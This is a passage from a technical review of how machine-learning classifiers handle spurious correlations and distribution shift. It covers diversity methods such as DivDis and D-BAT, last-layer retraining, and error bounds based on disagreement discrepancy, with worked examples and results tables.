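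Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm picked one of 20 models at random to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of this agreement may be justified, because models that can recognize a poor fit should all reject it. But rejections from all 20 firms are not necessarily 20 independent judgments of the applicant.

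*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports shared mistakes. When models fail a question on its benchmark, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote therefore failed mostly because too many models shared a mistake, not because none of them could give the right answer.

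Questions that every model gets wrong are closer to the case where all the heads have learned the wrong concept. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong in a test of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of ten options, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Anyone who relied on agreement would have been very sure of those seven answers. Even here, the models may have had the knowledge and failed to use it, or the answer key may be wrong.

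None of these studies shows that the models were unable to express a concept. Showing that would require training them on correct answers and finding that they still could not learn the rule. Kim and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that different models' internal representations of text can be translated into one another, which suggests how separate networks could end up with the same blind spot. If networks converge on similar features, they may also discard similar ones, but similar features alone don't show that anything is missing.

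### Concept detectors for birds and coloured shapes

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) examine concepts more directly in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In a concept bottleneck model, a detector finds named concepts in an image, such as black wings or grey legs, and a linear head then chooses a label using only those concepts. Their main test uses 112 bird attributes as concepts and 200 species as labels.

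They trained five such models from different random starts and measured how much the models disagreed about each test image. The rank correlation between disagreement and correctness was between −0.46 and −0.48, depending on the training method. A correlation of 0 would mean disagreement gives no information about errors. If each image counts as either right or wrong, the strongest possible value at the models' accuracy of about 77% is roughly −0.72, not −1. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but the models disagreed little on some images they got wrong and a lot on some they got right.

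Disagreement among the detectors correctly warned of an error on a photograph of a groove-billed ani. Their probabilities for grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model wrongly labelled the bird a shiny cowbird, another dark species. The five detectors had the same architecture, pretraining and data, so their shared errors are unsurprising. The bird test does not show a concept that the detectors cannot express, because they recognized all 112 attributes well above chance.

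A second test used artificial images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez varied how much weight training gave to the concept labels relative to the final label. They then paired one model's detector with another model's head.

| Weight on concept labels | Accuracy of the original models | Accuracy after swapping | Concepts detected correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
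| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the five models label almost every image correctly, so they also agree on almost every image. But their detectors identify the intended concepts little better than chance. Each model has learned its own way of encoding the answer in its detectors' outputs, so a head doesn't work with another model's detectors. The same architecture learned the concepts when the weight was 1, so it can represent them, but training at the lowest weight did too little to make the models learn them.

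Swapping parts can thus expose a problem even when the models agree on the final labels, but only if they have gone wrong in different ways. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez mention a wing detector trained only on wings against a blue background, which may use the background as evidence even though it was trained on concept labels. Swapping two detectors that had both learned "blue background" would not reduce accuracy, so someone would need labelled pictures of wings against other backgrounds to find the mistake.

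## What happens when the network beneath the heads is changed

A network's architecture and pretraining affect which concepts its heads can express and which ones they tend to learn. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Harold Benoit and colleagues studied this by keeping the diversity methods fixed and changing the network beneath them. They used DivDis, whose heads share an encoder, and D-BAT, which trains a second network to contradict the first.

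### Ten networks, two methods and two datasets

Benoit and colleagues used two datasets. Waterbirds-CC is the version of Waterbirds where the background matches the type of bird in every source image. Office-Home contains images of 65 categories of objects in four styles. Its source images were product pictures and clip art, and its target images were real-world photographs.

The researchers tried ten networks, each either a ResNet-50 or a more recent architecture, the vision transformer (ViT). Two started from random weights, and eight had been pretrained in different ways on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both methods produced two classifiers, and the researchers assumed someone would always pick the better one, so a bad choice between them cannot explain a low score. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home for six of the ten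 networks.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 25.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (without labels) | 49.4% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 70.5% | 67.7% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| ViT, DINO (without labels) | 11.2% | 47.6% | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| ViT, MAE (without labels) | 38.9% | 55.5% | 47.9% | 61.9% |
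| ViT, with labels | 22.7% | 57.2% | 70.7% | 79.2% |

The second-best network scores 10 to 21 points below the best, depending on the method and dataset. No network is best on both datasets. The ViT pretrained with labels leads on Office-Home, but with DivDis it reaches only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to which network will do best, since the ViT with MAE pretraining has the highest ImageNet accuracy but does not lead with any method on either dataset.

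A low score in this table does not show that the network was unable to express the intended concept. The ViT with DINO pretraining scores 10.3% on Office-Home with DivDis but 55.5% with ordinary training, which has no diversity objective, so DivDis must have failed there for some other reason. On Waterbirds-CC, the ViT pretrained with labels does much better with D-BAT than with DivDis, which also suggests that the problem lies in the search rather than the network.

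### Adding more heads

Adding heads to the second-best network did not come close to closing the gap with the best one, which suggests that the heads don't miss the intended concept just because there are too few of them. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and dataset and raised the number of classifiers from two to five. On Waterbirds-CC, the best DivDis head fell from 49.4% to 48.4%, and the best D-BAT network stayed at 57.1%. On Office-Home, DivDis fell from 55.9% to 53.1%, while D-BAT rose from 61.9% to 62.6%.

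DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. A preliminary investigation suggested that training optimized the diversity objective poorly with more than about eight heads. The objective averages the penalty over all pairs of heads, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs. Two heads that give identical answers therefore add only 1/2,016 of the penalty they would add if they were the only two. The researchers suggest that penalizing the most similar pair might work better. The result with 64 heads is therefore better evidence about this objective than about what a thorough search would find.

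### Many different heads that are all no better than chance

Even a perfectly optimized diversity objective can fail if the class of functions is very rich. Benoit and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2. Suppose there are N target images and two categories, and the class is rich enough for a head to fit every source label and still label the target images in any way at all. Then there are 2N − 1 heads such that

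- any two of them agree on at most half of the target images, and
- none of them is right on more than half.

The proof uses the Hadamard code, an error-correcting code made up of 2N strings of N binary digits, any two of which differ in at least half of their positions. (Such a code exists whenever N is a power of two, for example.) Each string can serve as one head's answers on the target images. Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change the number of differences between any two strings, so one can choose flips that turn one string into the correct labels. Every other string then differs from the correct labels in at least half of its positions. Removing the correct string leaves 2N − 1 heads, none of them better than chance.

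Four target images, one for each combination of animal and background, are enough to show the construction. The correct answers are cow, cow, camel, camel.

| Rule of the head | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cow" | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow | 2 |
| Always "camel" | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel | 2 |
| "Cow" if grass | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel | 2 |
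| "Cow" if sand | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| "Cow" if the animal is in its usual setting | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| "Cow" if the animal is in an unusual setting | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel | 2 |
| Animal, with the answers reversed | Camel | Camel | Cow | Cow | 0 |

Any two of these seven heads disagree on at least two images, so the set would score highly on a diversity objective, but no head labels more than two images correctly. A head in such a rich class can fit the source labels and follow a different rule on new images, so even the rules that look incompatible with those labels are possible. With 1,024 target images, 2,047 heads could all miss the intended concept in this way.

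In Example A, the narrow class allowed the linear heads only one answer when both switches were up, so they had to agree and were wrong. In the rich class of Proposition 2, the heads can disagree as much as the objective requires and still all be wrong. Adding heads does not help in either case. For the method to work, the class must contain the intended concept, and training must favour that concept over the enormous number of other functions that fit the labels.

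The proposition shows only that such a set of heads exists, and training does not produce labellings at random. To check this, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on a head's answers, from different starting points, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. Their "agreement score" is this rate, not the agreement among the diverse heads. On Waterbirds, without pretraining, the score was 0.55 for random labels, 0.84 for the intended concept, 0.89 for D-BAT's rules and 0.91 for those of DivDis. Both methods had therefore found regular rules that networks learn easily, but these were mostly the wrong rules, with worst-group accuracies of 25.3% and 28.9%.

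### An MLP against a ResNet-18

Another experiment shows that the better choice of network can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no built-in assumptions about how images are laid out, with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network that detects local patterns. They split the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and used this split as the intended concept. They took two rival concepts from earlier research, one that is especially easy for MLPs to learn and one that is especially easy for ResNet-18s.

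All three concepts give the same answer on the roughly 12,000 source images, so each network first learned the rival concept it was biased towards. D-BAT then trained a second network to disagree with the first on about 24,000 unlabelled images. This works best if the first network is wrong on all of those images, because the opposite answers are then the intended ones, so the researchers built one unlabelled set to suit each architecture.

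| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's rival is always wrong, and the ResNet's is right half of the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's rival is always wrong, and the MLP's is right half of the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each architecture does well on one set and only slightly better than chance on the other, although the source data never change. MLPs can probably learn the concept, since the MLP reached 89.2% on the first set, but this is not certain because the two sets contain partly different images. Testing the MLP only on the second set could have suggested the opposite. A ViT and a ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, but the ViT still reached 68.1% on its weaker set.

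The researchers built these datasets to make one architecture fail, so the experiment does not show how often such failures happen in practice. They also ran it only with D-BAT. DivDis trains its heads at the same time, which makes a similar test hard to design.

### What the accuracy of the best head leaves open

Benoit and colleagues report the best head's accuracy but not how often the heads agreed. A low score means no head had learned the intended concept well. The heads may have agreed on wrong answers, or they may have disagreed and prompted questions to a person.

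With two categories, one of two heads is right whenever they disagree. If their accuracies on some set of images are a1 and a2, then

share of images that both get wrong ≥ 1 − (a1 + a2).

If both DivDis heads on the ViT pretrained with labels scored 22.7% on the same group of Waterbirds images, they would share a wrong answer on at least 54.6% of that group. But the heads may do worst on different groups, one on waterbirds over land and the other on landbirds over water, and the bound then gives no information. For two heads that are each right on half of the images, the bound is 0, and they could agree on every image or on none.

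The study is therefore good evidence that a diversity objective often fails to find the intended concept and that the choice of network matters a great deal, but it doesn't document a case in which the heads agree and have all learned the wrong concept.

### Retraining only the last layer

Other experiments suggest that pretrained networks usually retain the intended concept, even when their predictions ignore it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) use a method they call deep feature reweighting. They train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and replace that layer with a new linear head. They then train the new head on a small labelled set in which every combination of category and rival feature is equally common. Since the encoder does not change, any improvement must come from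 information already in the features.

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after.

| Dataset and training of the encoder | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, without birds on unusual backgrounds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds, no pretraining | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, without blond men | 21.7% | 89.0% |
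| CelebA, no pretraining | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Coloured digits, colour always matching the label | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The second row is the most relevant because its encoder learned from data with a complete spurious correlation. The original head does badly, but a linear head can still reach 89.9% on the same features. In a related test, Kirichenko and colleagues showed the same birds on a plain grey background to a network trained on such data. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% without retraining, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on data with no correlation.

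Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure, retraining the last layer, to compare encoders. Group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After retraining, Group DRO scored 90% and ordinary training scored 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, rather than the features themselves. Across all their datasets, no special training method improved the final result by more than one or two points.

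Pretraining had a much larger effect. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds still reached 88.2% with a new last layer. A larger network pretrained on more categories reached 94%, and further training on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger pretraining set includes many of the Waterbirds species as categories, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns good features.

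They also trained linear heads to identify the background from the same features, and these heads had a worst-group accuracy above 91%. A ResNet-50's features can therefore support one head that classifies birds and another that classifies backgrounds, which is the pair a diversity method should find. Benoit and colleagues' best score with this architecture was 70.5%, about 20 points below the 89.9% of a head trained with labels. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap probably comes from the search for heads.

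### Encoders that lose the concept

The table also shows that a labelled head on Waterbirds reaches only 53.9% without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 4,800 images, which makes it hard to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, a new head reaches 85.0% without pretraining.

Their clearest failure is close to Example B. They trained a network from scratch on digit-and-vehicle images like those in the DivDis test, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head could not reliably tell cars from trucks using the network's features. It was about as accurate as a head on a network trained only on the digits, which scored 61.4%. Including the vehicles in training had added little or no information about them to the features. Linear heads on this frozen encoder would have little information to use except the digit. DivDis,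 which does not freeze its encoder, did better on similar images.

When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images instead of 100%, a new head could identify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. A few exceptions in the training data can therefore determine whether the same encoder architecture retains or loses a concept. The concept's complexity also matters. When the lower half of the image showed a coat or a dress instead of a vehicle, a new head did well even if the digit had matched the clothing in every training image.

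Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on texture bias. ImageNet networks tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Training a new last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Later studies found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the classifiers susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why the method sometimes helps even without a balanced labelled set. They found that it helped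 mainly because the labelled set, or the weighting of its examples, was better balanced than the original training data. With the same imbalance as in training, a new last layer brought no improvement. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis, which was that the cause lay in a difference between how networks represent familiar and new images. They also note that the method depends on the encoder having already learned the intended features.

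These results affect how to interpret agreement among the heads. An earlier illustration gave an inexpressible concept a prior probability of 0.2, but 0.05 may be more reasonable for ordinary photographs and a well-pretrained encoder. Suppose the other priors are 0.55 that no rival differs and 0.40 that there is a disagreement to find, which training misses 60% of the time. Suppose also that the chances of agreement in the other two cases are the same as before. After the heads agree, the probabilities are then about 0.65 that no rival differs, 0.30 that training missed the disagreement, and 0.06 that the concept is inexpressible. The last probability should be much higher for an encoder trained from scratch on a small dataset with a complete correlation.

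### Training one head with target labels

Last-layer retraining can also serve as a diagnostic test for a particular set of heads. It takes four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder that the heads share.
2. Label some target inputs, including inputs on which the heads agree, and set part of them aside.
3. Train one new head of the same kind on the remaining target labels together with the source data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the target labels set aside and on source data.

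If the new head does well on both the source and target inputs, the intended concept was expressible, at least approximately. The diversity method could have found this head but didn't, so training for longer or using a different diversity objective may help. The new head has to do well on the source inputs too, because a head that gets them wrong is outside the consistent set, and a diversity method would not search there.

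When a new head fails, the result is harder to interpret. The features may lack the concept, the head class may be too narrow, or the head may have had too few labels or a poor fitting procedure. Using a small labelled set from Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% by retraining only the last layer, but 35.6% by retraining every layer from scratch. The full network can express everything that the last layer can, so its low score must come from the training rather than from too narrow a class of functions.

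The fitting procedure matters even for a linear head. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a head to 2,048 features with about 500 labels, a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. The head then doesn't need a very large weight to use a concept that the encoder records only faintly. The paper finds that whitening makes linear heads rely less on simple features, but notes that the simple features are not always the spurious ones.

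Several checks can narrow down the cause of a failure:

- **Accuracy on the labels used for training.** A perfect fit means nothing if the features outnumber the labels. But if there are far more labels than features and a well-optimized head still cannot fit them, the head class or the features are probably at fault, unless many of the labels are wrong.
- **The effect of more labels.** If accuracy on the labels set aside keeps rising as the training set doubles, the head needs more data. If it levels off at a low value, the features or the head class are more likely to be the problem.
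- **A more flexible head.** As with Examples A and B, this separates a narrow head class from missing features, provided that the flexible head has plenty of data.
- **Access to earlier layers.** Many image networks average their features over the whole picture before the last layer, which can blur a small object. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) studies an attention mechanism that combines the features of a trained convolutional network in a different way. If such a head succeeds, the network had the information but lost it in the averaging.

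The choice of target inputs also matters. If only 100 of 1,000 target images have an unusual background, a head that classifies by background is right on 90% of the full set and might appear to pass. The test therefore needs enough images from each group, or at least enough that distinguish the intended concept from rival ones. With 25 test images in a group and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6 points, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

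A frozen encoder also gives an incomplete test of DivDis and D-BAT, because their final features may lack a concept that the whole network could have learned. Testing the whole network would require training all of it with target labels, which usually takes many more labels than training a linear head.

The diagnostic needs many more labels than the usual DivDis budget of 16, so it is most useful after random checks have found errors in the heads' shared answers. It then helps show whether the search, the heads or the encoder needs repair. If the labelled head succeeds, it can also replace the others as the classifier.

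## An error bound built on a failed search for disagreement

Training a new head with target labels can show whether the shared features express the intended concept, but many users have no target labels. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) propose a method that needs only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They train a second classifier to disagree with the first as much as possible on target data, then convert the disagreement they find into an upper bound on the first classifier's error, which is lower when they find less disagreement.

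### Disagreement discrepancy

The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers h and k is

Δ(h, k) = share of target inputs on which they differ − share of source inputs on which they differ.

If they differ on 22% of target inputs and 2% of source inputs, the discrepancy is 0.20. It is negative if they differ more often on source data.

Now let k be the intended concept, c. Since c gives the right answer to every input, h differs from c exactly where h is wrong. Δ(h, c) is therefore the target error of h minus its source error, and rearranging gives

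target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, c).

This holds for any classifier and any two sets of data, as long as the same concept determines the right answers in both. The source error is easy to measure, but Δ(h, c) is unknown without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore look for a measurable quantity that is at least as large as Δ(h, c).

### The critic

This quantity comes from a critic, a second classifier trained to maximize its discrepancy with h. The training loss rewards agreement with h on source inputs and disagreement on target inputs. Unlike a head in a diversity method, the critic doesn't have to fit the source data perfectly. It may differ from h on a few source inputs if this lets it differ on many more target inputs.

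The critic is a linear head on the frozen encoder of h. Its input is either the features or the logits, which are h's scores for each category. Logits are far fewer than features, so a critic on logits can compute fewer functions and usually gives a smaller error bound. Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

They then assume that the intended concept has no larger a discrepancy with h than the critic does:

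Δ(h, c) ≤ Δ(h, critic).

Substituting this into the identity gives

target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h, critic).

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption and the bound are equivalent, apart from sampling error. The target error exceeds the bound exactly when the assumption is false, so the bound is no more believable than the assumption.

### The bound for finite samples

In practice, one measures the source error and the discrepancy on held-out samples of n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg prove that, under the assumption, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

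target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √[ (n_S + 4·n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ].

The last term corrects for chance. The 4 appears because one source example can move the total up or down by 1/n_S, while one target example can only leave it unchanged or raise it by 1/n_T. The source range is twice as wide, and the inequality used in the proof squares the ranges.

Suppose h has a source error of 5%, the measured discrepancy is 0.20, both samples contain 5,000 inputs and δ is 0.01. The correction is

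√(25,000 × 4.605 / 50,000,000) ≈ 0.048.

The bound on the target error is 5 + 20 + 4.8, or about 30%. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the correction would be about 19 points instead of 4.8, and the bound would be 44%.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. In some, the target data showed the same kinds of object in another style, such as drawings instead of photographs. In others, the target data were satellite images from later years or tissue samples from different hospitals. They trained the classifiers with five methods. Two of these, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, meaning they train the encoder to make source and target inputs hard to tell apart.

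The table compares the bound with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from how many target predictions exceed a confidence threshold set on source data. The gap is the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy. A prediction holds if the actual error is no higher than predicted.

| Method | Gap, other encoders | Held, other encoders | Gap, domain-adversarial | Held, domain-adversarial |
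|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 9.4 points | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, without the correction | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 6.4 points | 41.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points | 18.3% |

ATC aims to estimate the error rather than bound it, so its estimates would ideally be too low about half the time. With ordinary encoders, they were too low in 70% of cases. The critic's bound was almost always valid for those encoders, but a gap of 15 points means that a user whose classifier was 80% accurate might learn only that it was at least 65% accurate.

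Rosenfeld and Garg also made ATC more cautious by subtracting a fixed amount, set using the other datasets, from its predictions. This version held 94.4% of the time with the same 15-point gap, but when it failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic on logits.

These results are good evidence that the bound holds under common changes in image style, place and time. None of the 11 datasets was built around a complete spurious correlation, so the results are weaker evidence that it holds for a classifier that has learned the background instead of the animal.

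### Failures with domain-adversarial encoders

Rosenfeld and Garg expected the failures with domain-adversarial encoders. Suppose someone uses h and the critic to guess where an input came from, answering "source" if they agree and "target" if they differ. Let d_S and d_T be the shares of source and target inputs on which they differ. With equal numbers of both, the guesses are right with frequency

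[(1 − d_S) + d_T] / 2 = (1 + Δ(h, critic)) / 2.

A discrepancy of 0.20 would make 60% of the guesses correct. If the encoder's training ensures that no such rule can guess correctly more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10. The classifier may still make many errors on target data, because making two sets of features look alike does not ensure that each image keeps the features of its own category. With logits, the bound failed in a quarter of these cases, by 5.3 points on average.

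### The case for the assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg mainly argue that nobody chooses real labels to make a particular classifier fail. The intended concept is fixed before h exists, whereas the critic is the worst alternative to h that training can find. If the class of critics is rich enough, it should contain some function that differs from h on target data more than the intended concept does. In one of their examples, a linear classifier separates circles from squares. A contrived labelling could make it wrong on every target point, but simpler labellings that fit the source data make it wrong on about half, and the critic's discrepancy with it is about 0.5. They note that a truly worst-case labelling would give a test accuracy of exactly 0%, which rarely happens.

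They also argue that deep features are rich enough for this purpose, citing the work on retraining the last layer. They combine the two arguments into a principle. If every reasonably simple function that roughly fits the source labels would imply a low target error for h, then it is more likely that the error is low than that the intended concept is very complex.

The principle's weak point is that simplicity depends on the features. "Cow or camel" is a simple rule for someone looking at the photographs, but a head cannot apply it if its encoder has kept only the background. The intended concept can therefore fall outside the critic's class without being complex or adversarial.

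Rosenfeld and Garg found that a narrower class of critics can make the bound fail. They gave the critic only the top principal components of the features, the directions in which the features vary most, and gradually reduced the number of components. The bound fell, as expected, and eventually dropped below the actual error for many of the target datasets.

They noticed that critics with too few components also trained more slowly and less smoothly. They used this to define a "validity score", the highest agreement with h on source data divided by the sum of that agreement's rises and falls up to its peak. The score is 1 if agreement never falls on the way up. It correlates roughly with how far the bound lies above the actual error, but they describe it as far from perfect.

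Target labels allow a stricter check. If the measured target error lies far enough below the measured source error plus discrepancy, the assumption almost certainly holds. The required margin is

√[ 2 · (n_S + n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (n_S · n_T) ].

With 5,000 inputs in each sample and δ set to one in a million, this is about 10.5 points. In the earlier example, where source error and discrepancy add to 25%, a measured target error of 14.5% or less would confirm the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this check to encoders that were not domain-adversarial, using target sets of at least 500 images. It confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits. The remaining cases are undecided, because the assumption can be true even when the check doesn't confirm it. Someone with the target labels could measure the error directly, so the check is mainly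 useful for judging whether to trust the method on later data.

### Example A with unlimited data

The two constructed examples show how the bound behaves when the critic's class excludes the intended concept. With unlimited data, the correction for chance disappears and only the assumption matters.

In Example A, let the source data be spread evenly over the three labelled switch positions and the target data evenly over all four. The classifier h computes "at least one switch is up", so its source error is 0 and its target error is 1/4.

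If a critic differs from h at a source position, it gains 1/4 on the target data and loses 1/3 on the source data, a net loss of 1/12. If it differs at (1,1), which is absent from the source data, it gains 1/4 and loses nothing. The ideal critic would differ from h only at (1,1), but it would have to compute XOR, which no linear critic can do.

| Critic's rule | Differs from h on target | Differs from h on source | Discrepancy | Linear |
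|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one switch is up | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | No |
| Not both switches are up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Only the lower switch is up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Always 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/12 | Yes |
| At least one switch is up | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

To differ at (1,1), a linear critic must also differ at at least one source position, so its best discrepancy is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. This gives a bound of 16.7%, but the true error is 25%.

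The bound is wrong, but it gives some warning. The critic can disagree at (1,1) by making a source error, which linear heads that had to fit every source label could not do.

Even this partial warning depends on training, which minimizes a smooth loss instead of maximizing the discrepancy directly. With two categories, this is an ordinary logistic loss, with h's answers as the labels on source data and the opposite answers as the labels on target data. Among all linear critics in Example A, the one with the lowest total loss scores about 0.26 when both switches are down, −0.26 when one is up and −0.77 when both are up. It therefore outputs the opposite of h at all four positions. Because it disagrees with h on all the source data as well as all the target data, its discrepancy is 0, and so is the bound. Keeping the best of several training runs may avoid this result, since a run that stops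 early can end with a better critic.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that with two categories, minimizing this loss over all possible functions maximizes the discrepancy. The proof doesn't apply to linear critics on u and v, which are a much smaller class. Adding the product uv as a feature lets the critic set its answer at each position separately. Training then leads it to agree with h at the three source positions and differ at (1,1), which gives a bound of exactly 25%.

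### Example B with unlimited data

In Example B, the encoder keeps only the background, and h predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It makes no errors on the source data but misclassifies half of the target data. A critic on this encoder has four possible rules.

| Critic's rule | Differs from h on target | Differs from h on source | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow if grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
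| Always "cow" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always "camel" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cow if sand | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Grass appears in half of the source images and half of the target images, so the critic cannot distinguish the two sets and every discrepancy is 0. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 = 0, although the true error is 50%. If the target data contained only the 500 images with unusual backgrounds, h would be wrong on all of them and the bound would still be 0.

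With 5,000 images in each sample, the correction for chance raises the bound to about 5%. More images would make things slightly worse, because the correction would shrink towards 0, lowering the bound.

This encoder hides the difference between source and target data as well as a perfectly domain-adversarial encoder would, although it wasn't trained to. If the mix of backgrounds changed, the bound would be positive but still unreliable. For example, if 80% of the target images showed grass, and half of the animals on each background were cows, the critic "always camel" would have a discrepancy of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while the true error would still be 50%. The bound would reflect the increase in grass backgrounds, which is unrelated to how many animals h misclassifies.

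### What a failed search licenses

When a critic finds little disagreement with h, the target error is low if the critic's class contains a classifier that disagrees with h at least as much as the intended concept does. This condition is weaker than expressibility, which D-BAT's inequality required, because that classifier can use an entirely different rule from the intended concept.

The bound can hold in Example A if the target data are less even. Suppose (1,1) still makes up a quarter of the target data, but (1,0) makes up half and the other two positions an eighth each. A linear critic that answers 1 only at (0,1) differs from h at (1,0) and (1,1), which make up 3/4 of the target data and 1/3 of the source data. The critic's discrepancy is therefore 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12. This gives a bound of 41.7%, which is valid because the true error is still 25%, even though no linear critic can compute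 XOR. The bound can therefore hold on many real datasets without showing that the features contain the intended concept.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give a more general bound that puts a price on an inexpressible concept. They consider the best joint classifier, the member of the class with the lowest sum of source error and target error. Calling that sum λ, they show that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ(h, best joint classifier) + λ.

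A perfectly trained critic always has at least as large a discrepancy as the best joint classifier, because both belong to the same hypothesis class. This removes the need for the doubtful assumption, but calculating λ requires target labels. In Example A, the best joint classifier is "at least one switch is up", with a λ of 0 + 1/4. In Example B, it is "cow if grass", with a λ of 0 + 1/2. Adding λ to the critic's discrepancy gives valid bounds of 5/12 in Example A and 1/2 in Example B.

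Since λ is unknown in practice, Mishra and Liu set it to 0, following Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming that one labelling rule applies to both source and target data. But a shared rule makes λ zero only if the class contains that rule. In both constructed examples, source and target share a rule, and λ is still positive.

### Later attempts to tighten and test the bound

Mishra and Liu mainly wanted to make the bound less pessimistic. When a target input closely resembles source inputs, the loss pushes the critic both to agree with h and to disagree with it. They argue that h should do about as well on such inputs as it does on source data, so there is no good reason to train the critic to disagree there. They train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give each target input less weight in the critic's loss the more it looks like a source input.

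For encoders that were not domain-adversarial, with critics on logits, this reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points. The share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, although a δ of 0.01 should allow only about 1% to fail. Mishra and Liu suspect their method sometimes overestimates how similar the two sets are. They also warn that if the features have lost important information about the target data, the apparent similarity makes the bound too optimistic. In Example B, an extreme case, no classifier could tell the source and target features apart, and every target image would lose half its weight.

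The work on surrogate losses addresses a different weakness, a critic that fails to find disagreement within its class. With more than two categories, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can make the critic agree with h where it should disagree. The ideal critic disagrees wherever an input is more common in the target data than in the source data. With ten categories, the best critic under their loss disagrees only where the input is at least 1.8 times as common in the target data. This lowers the measured discrepancy, so the bound looks tighter but is more likely to be wrong.

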